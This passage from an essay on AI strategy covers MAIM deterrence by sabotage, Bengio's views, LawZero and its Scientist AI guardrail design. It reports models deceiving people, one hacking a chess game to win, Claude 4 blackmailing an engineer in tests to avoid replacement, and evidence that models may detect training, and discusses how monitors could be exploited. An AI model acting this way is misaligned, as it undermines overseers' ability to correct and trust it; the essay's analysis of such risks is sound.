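MAIM is meant to restrain rivals by using their distrust of each other. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Much like Katzke and Futerman, they assume that states will see a rival's ASI project as a threat to their survival, whether the rival keeps control of the ASI or loses it. States may therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeds, through steps ranging from covert interference with a training run to physical damage to data centres.

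Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the threat is credible because large data centres are hard to protect, most laboratories have weak security and the chip supply is fragile. MAIM relies on acting first, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

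For deterrence by sabotage to be stable, states would have to explain in advance how they would escalate, discuss their red lines and give each other some view of their data centres. They would also have to build the data centres far from cities and avoid defending them so heavily that rivals saw the defences as a bid for dominance. But states might prefer to build them near cities. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that putting likely targets near civilians is one way to make a threat of retaliation more credible, because an attack then looks more likely to escalate.

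The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI develops new AI without human involvement. David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, objects that such a recursion could produce ASI within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. But everyone would notice an attack that shut down the power grid, whereas companies can automate AI research gradually, and a rival might not notice when humans were no longer involved.

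In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but blame them on the race to ASI, which they think would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM. Their reply answers critics who assume the race would otherwise be peaceful, but it is a weaker defence of announcing red lines, because a government that has announced them may feel obliged to act on doubtful intelligence to keep its threats credible.

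Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the scheme would fail. He and Oscar Delaney have also questioned whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, doubts that AGI would allow a reliable first strike against a nuclear power. If these doubts about a decisive advantage are justified, states have less reason to sabotage each other. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken fear could be enough to start an attack.

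Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat would deter anyone. If a rival sabotaged a state's project, the state would lose little more than it would by stopping the project itself. Suppose finishing the project is worth *V* more than stopping, a sabotaged state would lose a further *C*, and the chance of successful sabotage is *q*. Continuing is then worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qC* more than stopping on average, so the threat deters only if *q* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *C*). If *C* is zero, the threat never deters. If *V* is ten times *C*, the chance of sabotage has to be above about 91%. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also rejects deterrence as a way out of the race.

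Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it does not stop a determined state. That state would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow its research. Other states would see its refusal to negotiate as a warning of its intentions and could then justify stronger measures, which would raise *C* but also the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to an agreement, because states are unlikely to build a verification system without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage could provide one.

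### Bengio on deterrence

Bengio does not seem to have commented on MAIM by name. He came closest in the June 2026 Bloomberg interview, when asked whether AI would lead to mutual deterrence, as nuclear weapons had. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Pioneer Admits* (2026), he accepted that there were analogies but said AI differed because financial incentives push companies to go faster and neglect safety.

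Bengio's other arguments suggest further objections to MAIM, though this is inference. Sabotage might delay a rival's project, but it would not make any AI safe, including the AI of the country making the threat. It would also do little to restrain companies that stayed just below the red line. Bengio's call for very strong cyber and physical security at AI laboratories conflicts with MAIM, which works only if rivals can still sabotage each other's projects. Many defences against spies also keep out saboteurs, although a laboratory could protect its weights and leave its buildings exposed.

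Both a treaty and MAIM depend on states being able to see what their rivals are building. A register of chips would help inspectors, but saboteurs could also use it to find targets. Under a treaty, a country could use inspections to show that it posed no threat, which would give others less reason to attack. The parties would still need to agree on what to do about a violator, and disagreement over this was one reason the Baruch Plan failed.

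### Diplomacy in 2026

Bengio wants negotiations to move faster than they did after 1945. According to a summary of another June interview, *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026), he pointed out that almost 20 years passed between the first nuclear weapons and the negotiations of the early 1960s.

Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. That month the UN Secretary-General called for a framework on AI risks within a year.

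The incident channel could help each government tell an accident from an attack, which would be useful under either a treaty or deterrence. But none of these initiatives is a treaty with verification, so neither government yet has an agreed way to check what the other is building.

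## Laboratories outside the race: the 2023 proposal and LawZero

Negotiating a treaty could take years, and some developers would break one. In a 2023 blog post, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio asked whether humanity needed a "plan B" in case regulation failed. He proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, with mostly public funding, that would build safe AI to defend people against rogue AIs. He had outlined such research to the US Senate that July, and *AI and Catastrophic Risk* set out the whole plan in September.

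### A network in several democracies

A rogue AI might coordinate millions of computer viruses, or run large numbers of fake accounts that learn to persuade each person they talk to. Bengio thinks people facing a rogue AI smarter than themselves would need help from even smarter machines. He expects rogue AIs to use the latest published research, so the laboratories would keep secret both their defences and any discoveries that made AI more capable.

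He would spread the work over several countries, partly because everyone would be in danger if one democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then stopped being a democracy. Allies with comparable AI could maintain a balance of power. He also wants to avoid a single point of failure. If one laboratory created a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose, that AI would face several others at least as capable.

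More laboratories also mean more places where something can go wrong. If each of five laboratories had an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of creating a rogue AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10%. Bengio is betting that a rogue AI would be much less dangerous if other AIs were equally capable. But defensive AIs might not stop an engineered pandemic in time, and laboratories that share their methods may also make the same mistakes.

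Bengio wants the laboratories to be non-profit because investors expect growth. A company would keep its discoveries from competitors, which would slow the work on defences and might leave one firm far ahead. It would also want to sell AI that acts by itself, although AI that cannot do so is safer. Government funding is also risky, since a state might want to use the results against other countries or its political opponents. Bengio therefore proposes that democracies negotiate the funding and forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance, which he thinks would set off an arms race.

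The plan also addresses a side effect of regulation. Licences and limits on open distribution would leave the most dangerous AI with a few laboratories, so it matters greatly who runs them. Bengio prefers democracies because he expects authoritarian governments to make worse decisions about AI. He argues that a dictator tends to act on one interpretation of events, while a democracy weighs several. He later applied this principle of weighing several interpretations to the design of an AI system.

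### How the network might look to a rival

A government outside the coalition might see the network as one more competitor, much like Amodei's "entente" of democracies. The laboratories would do secret research at the frontier, try to build AI smarter than any rogue AI, and work closely with their members' national-security agencies. The ban on seeking dominance would restrict what the laboratories did with the results, but the members could drop the ban once they had the AI.

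Bengio proposes mostly institutional safeguards. An umbrella organisation would set rules for all the laboratories and could pool their computing power and some of their funding. It would work with a globally representative body that set safety standards for every country, including non-democracies. A link to the UN would help prevent power from concentrating in a few rich countries. The laboratories would also share some of their safety methods with everyone.

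Sharing would give other countries a reason to welcome the network, but they still would not know what the laboratories were withholding. Sharing also conflicts with the need for secrecy, because a method that makes AI safer may also reveal to an attacker how the defences work.

Governments jointly fund CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to do research that none could easily afford alone. However, its founding convention requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work, so outsiders have little to fear from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets safety standards and inspects nuclear sites that other organisations run. Bengio's umbrella organisation would coordinate research, as CERN does, and also set the rules for it. A rival would probably trust it only if independent inspectors could enter the laboratories, so the network would need much the same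 verification as a treaty.

### LawZero and its funders

On 3 June 2025 Bengio launched his own laboratory, LawZero. LawZero (2025) said it was structured as a non-profit to insulate it from market and government pressure. Mila incubated it in Montreal and became its operating partner. It had just over 15 researchers and aimed to build AI that was not itself an agent but could speed up scientific discovery, oversee AI agents and help people understand the risks of AI.

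In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio explains that he founded the organization because leading AI models had begun to deceive people and resist replacement. One model that was losing at chess hacked the computer to win. Anthropic found in tests that Claude 4 could blackmail an engineer to stop a newer version from replacing it.

LawZero's first donors included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. Eric Schmidt, a co-author of MAIM, founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife, Wendy, so his philanthropy has supported a project very different from MAIM's deterrence by sabotage. The announcement gave no sums, but The Logic cited a reported US$30 million in initial donations and said LawZero later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation.

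In February 2026, Canada and Germany named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September they announced public funding for LawZero. AFP reported that the two countries had awarded LawZero C$300 million (US$216 million) between them (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). LawZero (2026) wrote "up to" C$300 million, so the final amount could be lower. *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026), a November news release, confirms that both countries had announced investments.

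*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada. LawZero will then have a base in two democracies and funding from both, which brings it closer to the 2023 plan. But it is still one organisation, so it offers little protection against a single point of failure. Its government backers also want to reduce their dependence on foreign technology and help their companies compete. Those aims are much milder than military dominance, but they are the kind of national interest Bengio warned could come with public funding.

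### An AI that explains and predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe Scientist AI, the design that LawZero is developing. They argue that an AI poses the danger Bengio fears only if it combines intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but would have no goals and could only answer questions.

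It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Each theory gets a weight that depends on how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Every extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial weight, so a theory with ten extra bits of hidden instructions starts 1,024 times less likely. The inference machine averages over all the theories instead of choosing one.

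Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their lies and their wish to survive. Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would separately estimate whether it was true. It would keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder for the system to pursue a plan. Users could also ask for a forecast of a world in which nobody saw the answer, so that the system would gain nothing by influencing events.

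The method may not work at the necessary scale. By early 2025, researchers had used this kind of training only in narrow fields, where a fairly small neural network could generate the theories. Bengio and his colleagues therefore planned to build on existing language models in the short term.

### Using Scientist AI as a guardrail

Companies are building agents anyway, so Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for them. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. For example, three theories might fit the data but each predict a different chance that an action will cause harm.

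| Theory | Probability that the theory is right | Chance of harm if it is right | Contribution to the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 3.00% |

The average chance of harm is about 3.3%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would let the action through. But if theory C is right, the action would probably cause harm. The notice for one of Bengio's talks, GS AI seminars' *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, raises this problem in a question about what happens if the true theory is "a minority voice". A more cautious guardrail would use the worst prediction from any plausible theory, 60% here, and block the action.

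Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* proposes a rule close to this. The rule is to search for "cautious but plausible hypotheses", weighing how likely each theory is along with the harm it predicts. The aim is to produce an estimate at least as high as the chance of harm under the true theory, which nobody knows. This works only if the true theory is among those the system considers.

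The guardrail's decision also depends on which theories count as plausible. If it ignored every theory with a probability below 10%, it would drop theory C, and the worst remaining prediction would be 1%. If it included every theory, however unlikely, it might block almost everything. Bengio lists excessive caution among the unsolved problems, along with the time needed to search through theories while an agent waits and the risk that the agent will learn to exploit errors in the estimate. He and his colleagues tested the rule only in toy settings where they could calculate the probabilities exactly. A peer-reviewed version, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, followed in 2025.

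### What LawZero has published

LawZero's most important result so far is a July 2026 safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a catastrophe, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors would do this, and that training would not tend to produce them because it never rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers.

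The safety case includes a different guardrail, which compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. The odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. If the chance of harm without the action in the example were 0.1%, an average of 3.3% would make the odds of harm about 34 times as high, so this guardrail could block the action even though 3.3% is below the 5% limit. It also would not block an answer just because harm was likely anyway.

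The proof depends on conditions that nobody has yet met in a full-scale system. For example, Bengio and his colleagues specify how the system should separate facts from people's claims, but they don't provide a finished method for doing it. The proof also concerns the best estimate that the available data support, so even an honest predictor will miss a danger if the data contain no sign of it.

LawZero has also published experiments. In a study listed in its *Research*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models as they processed a sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. The models, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, often answered perfectly. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one used in training and the other sometimes used afterwards. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is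 in training, which would make its good behaviour during training less reassuring. This supports Bengio's case for checking every action, but it does not show that Scientist AI works.

### What a safe design would do to the race

If Scientist AI succeeds, companies and states will have a weaker excuse for racing. LawZero maintains in its announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits of AI safely. In the earlier two-state example, suppose safe AI raised each state's score for mutual restraint from 5 to 8. A state would then need to be only 50% confident that its rival would hold back, instead of 60%.

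An accurate predictor may still be less useful than an agent. Bengio wrote in 2023 that AI unable to act autonomously would have far fewer commercial uses. A company that sold only predictions could lose customers to one that sold agents, even if the predictions were better. LawZero is working on safe agents too, but the safety case does not cover them.

A guardrail would let companies keep selling agents, but Bengio and his colleagues say it must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the leading companies or persuade them to build the guardrail themselves. Checking every action with a second powerful system would take time and money, so a company in a close race would have an incentive to leave the guardrail out. Regulators could remove that incentive by requiring every company to use one.

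Scientist AI could also add to the danger. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, taking the actions it describes and reporting the results. The design is public, so somebody else could build it without the guardrail. Bengio and his colleagues want it to help researchers build safer ASI, but a tool that plans experiments well might speed up ordinary AI research just as much.

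Even if nobody ever lost control of ASI, a government could use it to design weapons or suppress opponents. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that preventing such misuse requires laws and international treaties as well as technical measures. A reliable way to control ASI might even make racing more attractive, as a low enough risk of catastrophe did in the two-state example. LawZero could therefore reduce the risk of losing control while making a treaty against domination more necessary.

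Even so, Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because of this research.

### The letter to company staff

On 8 October 2026, Transformer published an open letter by Bengio headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to release.

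He rejected the argument that the United States must automate AI research before China does, and each American company's belief that it must do so before its rivals. He thought neither country nor any of the companies was ready to build such AI safely, and he doubted that governments would regulate in time. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described colleagues resigned to the race. Coxon said they did their own work as safely as they could, even though they thought everything might spiral out of control.

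Bengio offered LawZero as an alternative. He wrote that it had no shareholders and a plan to raise billions more, but needed time and people. The letter was therefore partly a recruitment appeal, which gives readers a reason to compare LawZero with other places they could work but does not make its argument wrong.

He conceded that there were "real reasons" to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. They can see dangerous behaviour before a model is released and may be able to delay the release. If the most careful people leave, companies may replace them with people who worry less. The July letter on pacing AI research also carried weight partly because more than a thousand current employees had signed it. LawZero's guardrail would also need supporters inside the companies, because it can protect the public from an agent only if the agent's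 developer installs it.

These reasons are strongest for employees who can stop a release or get evidence to regulators. They are much weaker for someone whose safety work mainly helps the company release its next model sooner, and a skilled researcher in that position might slow the race more by leaving.
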